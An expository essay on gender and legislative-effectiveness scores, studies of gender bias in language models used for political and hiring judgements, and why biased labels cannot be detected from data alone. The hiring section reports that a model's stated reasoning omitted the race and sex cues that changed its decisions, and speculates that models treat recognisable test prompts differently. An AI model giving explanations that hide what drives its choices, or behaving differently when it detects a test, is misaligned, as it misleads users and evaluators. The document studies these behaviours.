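Women may also work harder for their districts. In *Gendered Vulnerability*, Lazarus and Steigerwalt (2018) argue that women in Congress have reason to feel less secure in their seats than men and put more work into keeping them. Anzia and Berry's 9% could then reflect how women spend their time rather than how talented they are. If women feel most at risk in conservative districts, a larger gap there would also make sense.

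A party comparing two newcomers needs to know which explanation is right. If women score higher because of selection, their advantage should shrink as the barriers fall, and a model trained on older records will overestimate it. If they score higher because of style, their advantage depends on whether the party wins a majority. If they score higher because they work harder, a woman in a safe seat may have less reason to do so.

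### Who gets the credit for a law

Committees decide which bills get a hearing, so a member's committee assignments can affect what happens to her bills. In the state legislatures that McGrath and colleagues studied, women's disadvantage in committee assignments did not automatically disappear where many members, including some leaders, were women.

A powerful seat in Congress can lower a member's effectiveness score. In Volden and colleagues' main regression, members of three powerful committees (Rules, Appropriations, and Ways and Means) scored 0.226 lower than similar colleagues, because the chairs introduce much of the important legislation that goes through those committees. The Speaker of the House scored 0.576 lower than otherwise expected, because Speakers introduce few bills. During the decades of Democratic control, Newt Gingrich, John Boehner and Dick Cheney all appeared on lists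 of the ten lowest-scoring members of the minority party. Gingrich and Boehner later became Speaker, and Cheney became vice-president. A model trained on these scores would have been a poor guide for a party looking for future leaders.

A bill's chance of becoming law also varies with its subject. In a later study, summarised by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Volden, Wiseman and Wittmer defined women's issues as the subjects on which congresswomen sponsor bills at a higher rate than men. Over more than 40 years, 4% of all House bills became law, compared with 2% of bills on women's issues and 1% when women sponsored them. The researchers trace the difference to committees. A woman who specialises in these subjects will probably score lower than an equally skilled colleague who works on something else, and the choice may not be entirely hers. Route Fifty reports research suggesting that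 women in state legislatures are pigeonholed into such issues.

Members can also lose credit for text that becomes law. Suppose a newcomer introduces a bill on water testing, and a committee chair copies the text into a larger bill that becomes law. Under the original scoring rules, the newcomer would gain only about 0.01 points for introducing a bill of average weight, while the chair would gain about 0.27 for that final stage alone.

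Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, count proposals that become law inside other bills ("hitchhikers") as successes. By this count, lawmaking is more productive, less partisan and less hierarchical than the usual measure suggests. The finding about hierarchy matters most for comparing women with men. If the usual measure exaggerates the advantage of senior members and chairs, it also understates women's average contribution in the decades when few women held those positions. Counting hitchhikers would not necessarily change the comparison between a woman and a man of the same rank.

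Even Volden and Wiseman's newer scores, which count bills enacted as part of other bills, can't credit every idea to the legislator who proposed it. Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first appearance in Congress. About 15% had been added so late in the process that he couldn't tell who proposed them.

### Work that leaves no bill

Volden and colleagues acknowledge that members also run large offices, negotiate in private and bring projects to their districts. Charles Hunt and Kristina Miler analysed nearly 90,000 newsletters that House members sent to constituents between 2009 and 2020. According to the Center's summary, they found that members publicised their advocacy and district work as well as their lawmaking.

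Women may do more constituent service than men. Kaslovsky and colleagues cite research in which constituents asked women legislators for more casework, such as help in dealing with a government agency. Lazarus, in *How women work harder to stay in Congress*, describes women's time as skewed towards constituents and warns that this has consequences for policy. Time spent on constituents' problems may leave less time for bills, and a woman who makes that choice looks worse at the job in the data.

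A developer could try to measure this work with the opinions of people who see it. The North Carolina Center for Public Policy Research asked state legislators, lobbyists and journalists to rank the effectiveness of every member of the legislature. Kaslovsky and colleagues used rankings from 1993 to 2015 to test whether women got less credit than men for the same achievements. They tracked how much each legislator's ranking changed after an achievement such as becoming a committee chair, and found little evidence that women gained less than men.

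This is reassuring about one kind of label bias, but the method would not detect another. If every insider marked every woman down by the same amount throughout her career, her ranking would still rise normally when she became a chair. Comparing women's rankings with men's would not necessarily reveal the bias either. In the example with bars of 50 and 60, if insiders took five points off every woman, elected women and men would have the same average rating, and the ratings would look fair. Kaslovsky and colleagues similarly note that women may have had to be more capable to get into the legislature, so equal treatment in the data could conceal bias.

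### Whether failed bills should count against a member

In an unpublished 2011 manuscript, Lazarus and Steigerwalt reached the opposite conclusion from Anzia and Berry, whose paper appeared the same year. The manuscript's method amounts to measuring hit rates, so the extra bills that majority-party women introduce count against them.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement. Minority-party women introduced about 5% more bills than comparable men and got 33% more enacted, so their hit rate was about 27% higher. A developer who switched from counting laws to measuring hit rates would therefore make women look worse than men only in the majority party.

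The Show-Me Institute makes a reasonable case for using the hit rate. It argues that counting bills confuses productivity with effectiveness, since a member can keep her staff busy writing bills that never pass. The institute wrongly claims that women introduce three times as many bills as men, when Anzia and Berry found about three more per Congress, but its objection doesn't depend on that error.

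Whether the hit rate is fair depends on why the extra bills fail. Some may be poorly prepared, and those should count against the sponsor. Others may be meant mainly for voters. Kaslovsky and colleagues cite a study in which women had to introduce twice as much legislation as men to face the same number of challengers at the next election. A bill that discourages a challenger has partly served its purpose even if it never gets a hearing, but it still lowers the sponsor's hit rate.

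Committees may also neglect good bills because women sponsored them. Volden and colleagues found that majority-party women's lead of about three bills disappeared in committee, and they were startled by how often committees gave women's bills no attention. They could not tell why. If prejudice was the reason, judging legislators by their hit rate penalizes women for the committees' prejudice. Counting laws instead would hide the problem, because majority-party women had about as many laws as comparable men. Had the women's additional bills succeeded as often as men's, they would have had about 17% more laws than those men.

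## How do current AI systems treat women and men in politics and hiring?

The legislator model is hypothetical, but researchers have tested real language models on politicians and, much more often, on job applicants. In the political tests, several models misidentified women as men or predicted votes less accurately when told the voter was a woman. In most of the recent hiring tests, the models slightly favored women over men with the same résumé. That result would be unexpected from models trained on text that mostly describes men in powerful jobs.

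### Speeches and votes in the European Parliament

*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) introduced EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 European Parliament speeches to the votes their speakers then cast. Five language models had to guess a speaker's sex from a speech and, in a separate task, predict from the topic and the speech whether the speaker voted for or against the proposal.

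LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, labelled 71% of the female speakers as men and 18% of the male speakers as women. Men gave 59% of the speeches in the test, but the model attributed about 77% to men, so it amplified the imbalance. Its accuracy was 60%, barely better than the 59% it would have scored by labelling every speaker a man.

Not all five models tend to mistake women for men, although Yang and colleagues describe this as a general tendency. The scores they report imply that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled about 29% of the women as men and 46% of the men as women. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also made slightly more mistakes about men than about women. Neither was much more accurate overall than LLaMA. Formal speeches contain few clues to the speaker's sex, so many answers depend on which sex the model guesses by default, and this varies between models.

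*ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o's explanations for 792 wrong guesses of a speaker's gender made with high confidence. The word "assertive" appeared 515 times as a sign of a man, and "emotional" appeared 183 times as a sign of a woman. When the explanation mentioned an economic topic, the model had guessed "male" 145 times and "female" 31 times. For human rights, the counts were 3 and 65. GPT-4o made only about 600 errors in the original test, so this analysis must include other speeches, and its counts don't contradict the error rates above. Because it covers only errors, it can't show how often the same clues led to a correct guess.

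For the voting task, Yang and colleagues added a line to the prompt giving the speaker's sex. They then labeled every speaker as a man, or every speaker as a woman, and left the speeches unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy when every speaker is called male | Accuracy when every speaker is called female |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4% | 78.3% |
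| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Most of the lost accuracy was on votes against a proposal, which suggests that the weaker models predicted too often that women would vote in favour.

Two further runs help to separate real effects from noise. One prompt gave every speaker's correct sex, and the other gave the opposite sex. Like the all-male and all-female runs, this pair presents each speech once as a man's and once as a woman's, so a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would have the same average accuracy in both pairs. Claude's averages differ by 2.2 points (82.1% and 79.9%), so its 3.1-point gap in the table could be mostly noise. Mistral-Large's averages differ by only 1 point, compared with a 7.2-point gap in the table, so the word "female" probably did make its predictions worse.

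Light fine-tuning did not make the models better at identifying women. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA and Mistral-Large further on 5,000 speeches labelled with the speaker's sex, adjusting only a small set of added weights. LLaMA's accuracy at guessing sex rose from 60.0% to 60.7%, but its F1 score for women fell from 37.2 to 19.9 out of 100. This score combines the share of women a model identified with the share of its "female" guesses that were right. Mistral-Large's score fell from 44.9 to 32.1. As in the senator example, always picking the more likely answer may have exaggerated the male majority.

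All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In the voting task, the most accurate models had the smallest gaps, but that doesn't show how today's models would perform.

### Simulated voters and generated pictures

Political scientists often study voters' prejudices by asking people to choose between two invented candidates whose characteristics vary at random. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the participants in six published experiments of this type with language models. Two of the experiments were about women candidates. Each simulated participant had the demographic profile of a real one and saw the same pairs of candidates as that person.

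The models roughly reproduced how popular each characteristic was, but they did not reliably match individual people's choices. Switching models often changed the estimated effects by more than sampling error would explain, so a party that tested its two newcomers on simulated voters could get a different winner by changing the model. Hung and colleagues measured the match across all characteristics together, so their results don't show whether simulated voters treat women better or worse than real voters do. Even the partial match may overstate the models' accuracy, because the original findings were probably in their training data. The study also used older, cheaper models, including GPT-4o.

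Image generators still draw mostly men when they depict people at work. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, made by four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and in 57.6% of those showing occupations historically dominated by women. SDXL, a widely used version, was more skewed than both an older version and a newer one.

Some image generators overrepresent women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that when the prompt was "a scientist", 4% of the people SDXL drew were women, compared with 32% for Meta's Emu and 76% for OpenAI's DALL-E. About 30% of real researchers are women, so DALL-E was further from the real share than SDXL was. We can't tell from these figures how the same systems would draw a member of Congress.

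### Choosing between two equal applicants

Hiring tests are closer to the party's problem because the model has to judge individual candidates. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six fairly small open models 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site. For each advertisement, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr X or Ms X, should get an interview. The share of answers favouring the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across the models.

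The researchers then reversed the order in which the prompt mentioned "Mr." and "Ms.".

| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Ministral chose almost entirely by position, which makes it look like the model most biased against women. The other differences are harder to dismiss because the averages still range from 18% to 93%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report that most of the models tend to favour men, but on these averages two models favour men, three favour women and one is close to even.

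The format also exaggerates any preference a model has. The two applicants differ only in their titles, so a very slight preference for one title can decide every case. Applicants on a real shortlist also differ in other ways, which would often outweigh such a preference.

A model can favour women overall and still follow stereotypes about which work suits them. The models were more likely to choose men for construction jobs and women for personal care. Llama-3.1 tended to choose the man when a job advert mentioned coding, hardware or finance, and the woman when it mentioned writing or recruitment. When the researchers adjusted each model so that it chose women for half of the jobs, most models chose them for the lower-paid half. The difference in advertised pay ranged from about 9% for Llama-3.1 to about 57% for Ministral, though with Llama-3 the women's jobs paid more. Gemma had chosen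 women most often before the adjustment, but after it Gemma divided occupations between the sexes more sharply than any other model.

### Résumé tests that favour women

Tests in which a model judges a whole résumé usually find smaller gaps, and in most recent tests the gap favours women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models accepted male and female applicants. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, significantly favoured men. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

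*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2025 study by David Rozado that covered 22 models and 70 professions and found a preference for women in nearly all the models. Another study in the review found that models modestly favoured female applicants. The review also cites a study in which ChatGPT, when screening résumés, reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions from male-dominated fields. Whether a model favours women or men may therefore depend on the wording of the job advertisement.

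The most detailed of these studies, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), compared simple hiring prompts with more realistic ones. The researchers gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. With a short, generic prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial gaps.

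Karvonen and Marks suspected that the careers page of Meta, one of the employers, caused the gaps because it praised diversity. They deleted those passages, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The gaps also appeared with text from Palantir, a defence and data company, for a job in Texas.

The models' explanations did not reveal these differences in treatment. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for white and male candidates. Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning the model wrote before answering for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's identity reversed the decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One of these résumés described an engineer with about 20 years of military IT experience. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview because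 it judged that the experience outweighed the résumé's poor presentation. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the presentation and the lack of technology company experience.

A further experiment confirmed that the models were using information that did not appear in their output. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short examples to find the directions in four open models' internal numbers that distinguished women from men and Black from White people. While the models judged the résumés, they shifted the numbers for every candidate to the midpoint of each direction. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point. The change lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

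The party therefore could not tell from a chatbot's stated reasons for preferring one newcomer whether sex had affected the choice. The same problem limits what anyone can conclude from GPT-4o's explanations of its guesses about members of the European Parliament.

### Harsher judgements of men

AI systems can also treat men and women differently when giving advice about people's conduct. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which a person describes their own bad behaviour and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, someone training for bird-mimicry competitions secretly listens to their training partner's practice recordings. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

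All ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged men more harshly than women in conflicts between partners. On average, they used 3.3 more punitive words in replies to men and put the whole blame on the writer 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5.4 fully blamed men 90% of the time and women 68% of the time. Replies to women contained more empathy and more explanation of why someone might act that way. The gaps tended to be smaller for more serious misconduct.

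In the scenarios about partners, the other person's sex changes along with the writer's, because a man writes about his girlfriend and a woman about her boyfriend. The difference could therefore come from how models respond to harm done to women as well as from how they respond to men. A second group of scenarios, about conflicts at work or in public, avoids this problem by leaving the other person's sex unstated. There the gap in full blame averaged only 6 points, and ratings of severity were nearly equal. Men still received more instructions and accusations, so the other person's sex can't explain the whole difference.

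Si and colleagues scored the replies with Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models under test, and this gives reason to doubt the scores. But when GPT-5.4 rescored the replies, the gap went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's sex also mostly agreed with the scores. The test covers only people who have clearly done something wrong, so it doesn't show that models would rate a male candidate's record more harshly.

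### What could reverse an inherited skew

Post-training is the best-supported explanation when a model's preference runs against the pattern in its pretraining data. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared pretrained models with the finished versions of the same models and found small demographic effects before post-training and much larger ones after it. Post-training shifted the models' internal representations of sex and race towards higher odds of hiring for women and racial minorities, but it shifted the representation of disability towards lower odds.

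The shift can be small or inconsistent. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), post-trained models were only about 1.1% to 1.5% more likely than their base versions to call back Black and female applicants, and the direction varied between models. The effect on age was more consistent, as eight of ten models became less favourable to older applicants. Older applicants had scored higher in the ChatGPT résumé test, so a result for one model may not apply to others.

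*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measured how often models made characters women after each of three stages of post-training. The models wrote stories about people in various occupations without being told their sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after training with automatically checked rewards. Stereotypes about occupations remained. For example, if a base model made 10% of its engineers and 60% of its teachers women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise these shares to 26% and 82%. A teacher would still be much more likely than an engineer to be a woman.

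This helps to reconcile the hiring results, because post-training can raise women's chances across occupations while leaving most of the inherited ranking of occupations in place. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but barely changed how demographic groups ranked.

The evidence from GAMA-Bench is more mixed. Post-training a small model, Qwen3-4B, reversed one gender skew, enlarged others and reduced at least one. In conflicts between partners, the base version used about one more punitive word for women than for men, while a post-trained version used 3.3 more for men. But the base version already put full blame on men more often. In public conflicts, it used 3.2 more punitive words for men, and post-training reduced that gap to 1.2.

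These comparisons show that post-training can change how a model treats women and men, but not which part of post-training is responsible. Developers may have tried to remove a bias against women and overcorrected, or the people who rated answers may have preferred replies that were kinder to women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the models' racial and gender gaps have a common mechanism because they tend to move together, but a correlation across thirteen models can't identify the cause.

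Refusals could also alter a measured preference. If a model declines to answer mainly when it would have chosen the man, women's share of the remaining answers rises even though no decision has changed in their favour. Llama-3.1 refused about 6% of the Indian job advertisements and chose the woman in 41% of the rest. Its overall rate would have been about 39% if it had chosen the man in every refused case and about 45% if it had chosen the woman, so it would have favoured men either way. The other five models refused at most 1.5% of the time, too rarely to explain their preferences.

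The wording of the prompt has a much larger effect. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that the share of answers choosing the woman fell to 11% when they told Llama-3.1 to answer as a disagreeable person, and rose above 95% when they told it to answer as someone very open to new experiences. When an advertisement asked for a man, the model chose the man 87% of the time. A single figure for a model's bias therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

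Some prompts may also resemble known tests. Researchers have published many experiments that swap the name on a short résumé, and a model could learn from them, or from similar examples in post-training, to treat both versions equally. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this idea, since the gaps appeared only when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. But Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the models recognised the simpler prompts as tests.

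High acceptance rates may be a simpler explanation for part of the change. With the simple prompts, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. When a model accepts 95% of equal numbers of women and men, the gap between them cannot exceed 10 points, and few candidates are close enough to the borderline for sex to matter. Adding details about the employer cut the acceptance rate of one model, Mistral Small, from 87% to 40%, and its racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Researchers could separate this explanation from recognition of the test by making the simple prompt stricter until the model accepted the same share of candidates as with the realistic one. If the gap still did not appear, recognition of the test would become more plausible, although it would not explain why the gap in the realistic prompts favours women.

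## Why can the data alone not show whether a pattern is prejudice?

Suppose a developer's table covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women who have served in Congress and, based on journalists' ratings, labels 40% of the men and 30% of the women as effective. The women may really have been less effective, or the journalists may have overlooked some effective women. A party would use the model's scores very differently in the two cases, but no analysis of the table can show which is true.

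### Two worlds with the same table

In world A, the label is right about everyone, so 40% of the men and 30% of the women were effective. In world B, 40% of each group were effective, but the label is right only about the men. It misses one in four of the effective women, perhaps because journalists credited their bills to better-known colleagues.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who were effective | 400 | 400 |
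| Men the label marks as effective | 400 | 400 |
| Women who were effective | 300 | 400 |
| Women the label marks as effective | 300 | 300 |

The developer sees only what the label marks, which is the same in both worlds. A statistical test must return the same answer for identical tables, so if it reports a biased label in world B, it also reports one in world A, where the label has no errors. Randomizing the test doesn't help, because its chance of reporting bias is still the same in both worlds.

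More rows of the same kind don't help either. With a million women in the table, the developer would know the marked rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the expected rate is exactly 30% in both worlds.

Other explanations also fit the table. Perhaps 30% of both women and men were effective, and the label wrongly marks one in seven of the ineffective men as effective. Or perhaps half of the women were effective, and the label wrongly marks two in five of them as ineffective. In that case, the women outperformed the men.

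Prejudice could also have caused the gap in world A. If party leaders kept women off the committees that write important bills, women may really have achieved less, and an accurate label would record that. The two worlds differ in whether the label is right, but women could have been treated unfairly in both.

### Why more columns do not help

A more detailed table may not help the developer tell the worlds apart, because both could produce it. Suppose the table shows that 400 of the women had served in a state legislature. The label marks 45% of them and 20% of the other 600 as effective, which again makes 300 women. In world A, those are the true rates. In world B, the label misses a quarter of the effective women in each group, so the true rates are 60% and about 27%, which makes 400 women.

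The same construction works for any number of features. For women with features x, let t(x) be the share who were effective, m(x) the share of those women whom the label misses, and r(x) the share whom the label marks. If the label never credits an ineffective woman, then

r(x) = t(x) × [1 − m(x)]

The table gives only the recorded rate, r(x). For any true rate t(x) above r(x), a miss rate of m(x) = 1 − r(x)/t(x) would produce exactly the same table. Adding columns does not solve this, because each one divides the women into smaller groups, and each group has its own unknown true rate and miss rate. The same problem would remain even if the features included the full text of every member's biography.

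### How a model passes fairness checks and still overlooks women

Developers often check a model with fairness metrics, which compare its results for different groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes two common ones. Equal opportunity requires the model to select the same share of effective people in each group (the true positive rate). Equalized odds also requires it to select the same share of ineffective people in each group (the false positive rate). Calibration, another common check, requires that people with the same score are effective equally often, whatever their group.

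Suppose a model reproduces the label perfectly. In world B, this is possible only if its features could be used to identify the women the label misses, for example because journalists ignored everyone on a particular committee. Measured against the label, the model selects every effective person in each group and no ineffective ones, so it passes all three checks in both worlds. But in world B it selects only 75% of the women who were actually effective.

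In world B, a better model that correctly selected all 400 effective women would not satisfy equalized odds. It would appear to have wrongly selected 100 of the 700 women labeled ineffective, so its measured false positive rate would be 14% for women and zero for men.

Demographic parity, which requires the model to select the same share of each group, doesn't distinguish the worlds either, because the model that copies the label fails in both. The developer could make it pass by selecting another 100 women at random from the 700. All 100 would be mistakes in world A, and in world B only about 14 would be women whom the label had missed.

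*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that fairness constraints can give a "false impression of fairness". If the labels are wrong equally often in both groups, a model that satisfies equalized odds on those labels also has equal true positive rates when measured against the correct labels. This guarantee fails when the error rates differ between groups, as they can when prejudice affects the labels.

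The measured direction of a gap can also be wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how an evaluation of reoffending predictions would change if the data missed some of the white defendants who reoffended. For some assumed shares of missed reoffenders, the true difference between the prediction error rates for Black and white defendants could have the opposite sign to the measured one.

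Wrong labels may make a model less fair than a shortage of data about a group does. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones and, separately, removed some of the group's members from the training data. Changing the labels harmed fairness considerably more. The researchers could measure this harm because they still had the original labels. The legislator model's developer has no such labels to compare against, and could put much effort into adding women to the training data without noticing that the labels are wrong.

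### Two assumptions people make instead

The table alone cannot show whether a pattern is prejudice, so anyone who draws a conclusion from it has to assume something about how the label relates to reality. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes the two most common assumptions. It distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements that stand in for them. For example, a college may want students with grit, but it has only their scores from a survey about grit.

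The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the measurements closely match the real qualities, as they do in World A. If the assumption holds, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar real qualities similarly.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the real qualities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from how people measured those qualities. World B satisfies this assumption. Friedler and colleagues prove that, when it holds, a rule that gives the groups similar outcomes does not discriminate between them. If the groups do differ in those qualities, the same rule discriminates against the group that performs better.

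Both assumptions can be false at once. If 35% of the women were effective and the label missed one in seven of them, it would still mark 30% of the women as effective. Half of the gap would then be real, and the rest would come from errors in the label.

The choice also depends on which quality the decision-maker cares about, and at what point in a person's life. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a college that might want to admit the students who have achieved the most by the time they apply, or those who had the most potential at birth. Someone could reasonably think two groups had equal potential at birth but unequal achievements because their schools were unequal. A party choosing candidates for next year's election mostly cares about what they can do now, so equal potential at birth would not be enough to justify treating world B as true.

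People can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy. They may accept that two groups currently perform differently but decide that an institution should not hold the difference against anyone, because its causes were outside people's control. No data could refute that position, since it is not a claim about how the groups perform.

A developer can at least make the assumption explicit. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to write it into a model as a short program. In its loan example, the program assigns each applicant a true label that nobody sees and includes errors that sometimes reverse it in the data. Others can then read and dispute the assumption, although writing it down does not test it.

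### Why a correct label is not always enough

Hardt and colleagues show that a related problem remains even if every label is right. They compare two situations in which a lender uses the score that best predicts who will repay a loan.

In the first scenario, people in one group are more likely to repay, for reasons the lender can't see. The lender has a measure of each applicant's financial activity, and the best score adds a point to it for members of that group and subtracts a point for everyone else. In the second scenario, the groups differ in wealth, and a person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, so the best score is the applicant's wealth. Most people would object to the first score as profiling and would object less to the second.

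Let A be 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and let Y be 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't. In the first situation, the odds of repaying are e^(2A) to 1, and financial activity X equals Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The best score is R = A + X, and someone with score R has odds of e^(2R) to 1. In the second situation, wealth has the same distribution within each group as A + X had in the first, and someone with wealth R has the same odds of e^(2R) to 1. Group, score and repayment therefore have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test based on these three can tell the situations apart.

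Adding the features to the data does not help much. Wealth can equal the group's point plus financial activity in every row, in which case both explanations fit every row. To choose between them, the lender has to know what the columns mean and which of them influence the others.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a question about causes. It discusses a well-known case at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department. The paper calls department a "resolving variable" if people accept its influence on admissions as fair, even though sex affects which department someone chooses. Any influence of sex that reaches the decision without passing through a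 resolving variable is "unresolved discrimination".

In the legislator model, the equivalent choice is whether to treat chairing a committee as a resolving variable. That would be reasonable if party leaders assigned chairs fairly, but the table doesn't record how they assigned them.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the observed data can determine in general whether the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The data can sometimes distinguish one causal structure from another if researchers assume "faithfulness", which means that no causal influences cancel each other exactly. But Kilbertus and colleagues warn that this assumption can easily fail for predictive models, because a developer may deliberately tune a model so that two influences cancel. Even if the assumption held, researchers could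 not tell world A from world B, because the true outcome is not in the data.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

A developer who makes strong enough assumptions can sometimes correct for a biased label. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that both groups have the same share of people who deserve a favourable label, that the best possible model is equally accurate for both, and that the label misses deserving members of one group at random. They prove that training for accuracy on the biased label while requiring equal opportunity then produces the model that is best on the true label, under conditions on the size of that group and the accuracy of the best model.

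Suppose 400 of the 1,000 women and 400 of the 1,000 men were effective, and the features identify them perfectly, but the label misses 60% of the effective women, marking only 160 of them as effective.

| Model | Errors measured against the label | Satisfies equal opportunity on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the effective men and no women | 160 | No |
| Selects all the effective men and women | 240 | Yes |
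| Selects nobody | 560 | Yes |

Ordinary training would select the model that rejects every woman, because that model makes the fewest errors. The equal opportunity constraint rules it out because it finds all of the men labeled effective but none of the women labeled effective. The correct model satisfies the constraint because the label missed effective women at random. The 160 women it marked are therefore a fair sample of the 400 effective women, and a model that finds all 400 also finds all 160.

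The method works if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the data, the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and the label correctly identifies at least some of the deserving people. Women hold about 28% of the seats in Congress, so a table of its current members would meet the condition on group size.

The assumption of equal true rates is much harder to satisfy. Blum and Stangl also describe a correction that gives extra weight to the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, and they estimate the share of favourable cases the label misses by comparing the two groups' rates. With rates of 30% for women and 40% for men, the developer would conclude that the label misses one effective woman in four, and would count each woman labelled effective about 1.56 times. The calculation is the same in both worlds, so it repairs the label in world B but damages a correct one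 in world A. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to other kinds of data and models, but the result still requires the most accurate model on the true data to be fair.

The right constraint also depends on the direction of the label's errors. If the label randomly misses effective women, true positive rates measured on it are still correct, but false positive rates are not. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses the opposite error, where the label randomly credits people who don't deserve it. In that case, a model with equal false positive rates on the biased data also has equal false positive rates on the true data, but having equal true positive rates on the biased data does not guarantee equal ones on the true data. A developer who doesn't know whether the journalists overlooked women or overrated men therefore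 doesn't know which of the two rates to rely on.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The worlds above differ only in the labels of people who served, but the table also leaves out everyone who didn't. Bail decisions have the same problem, known as selective labels. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, so released defendants can differ from detained ones whose records look the same. Voters similarly see candidates speak and debate, which a table of earlier careers doesn't capture.

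Suppose 1,000 women run for office, 400 win, and 200 of the winners prove effective. The share of all 1,000 who would be effective in office could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 600 losers would be, to 80%, if all of them would be. Labeling every winner's effectiveness correctly would not narrow this range, and neither would data from more elections, which would add more winners but still not show how the losers would have performed.

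*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) builds on work by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and others, and gives conditions under which researchers can narrow such a range to a single answer. Among people with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to how they would have performed, and everyone must have had some chance of being selected.

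*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable, because decision-makers consider some people such obvious rejections that those people never appear in the data. Congress before 1917 is an extreme case. It had no women members, so its records can't show how a woman would have performed.

Developers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which can distort fairness metrics. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a group's measured true positive rate equals its real rate multiplied by the number of people who would really succeed, divided by the number who would succeed according to the filled-in data. Suppose 100 women would be effective in office and a party selects 30 of them. The real rate is 30%. If the filled-in data show only 50 effective women, including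 those 30, the measured rate is 60%, and the party appears twice as good at selecting effective women as it really is.

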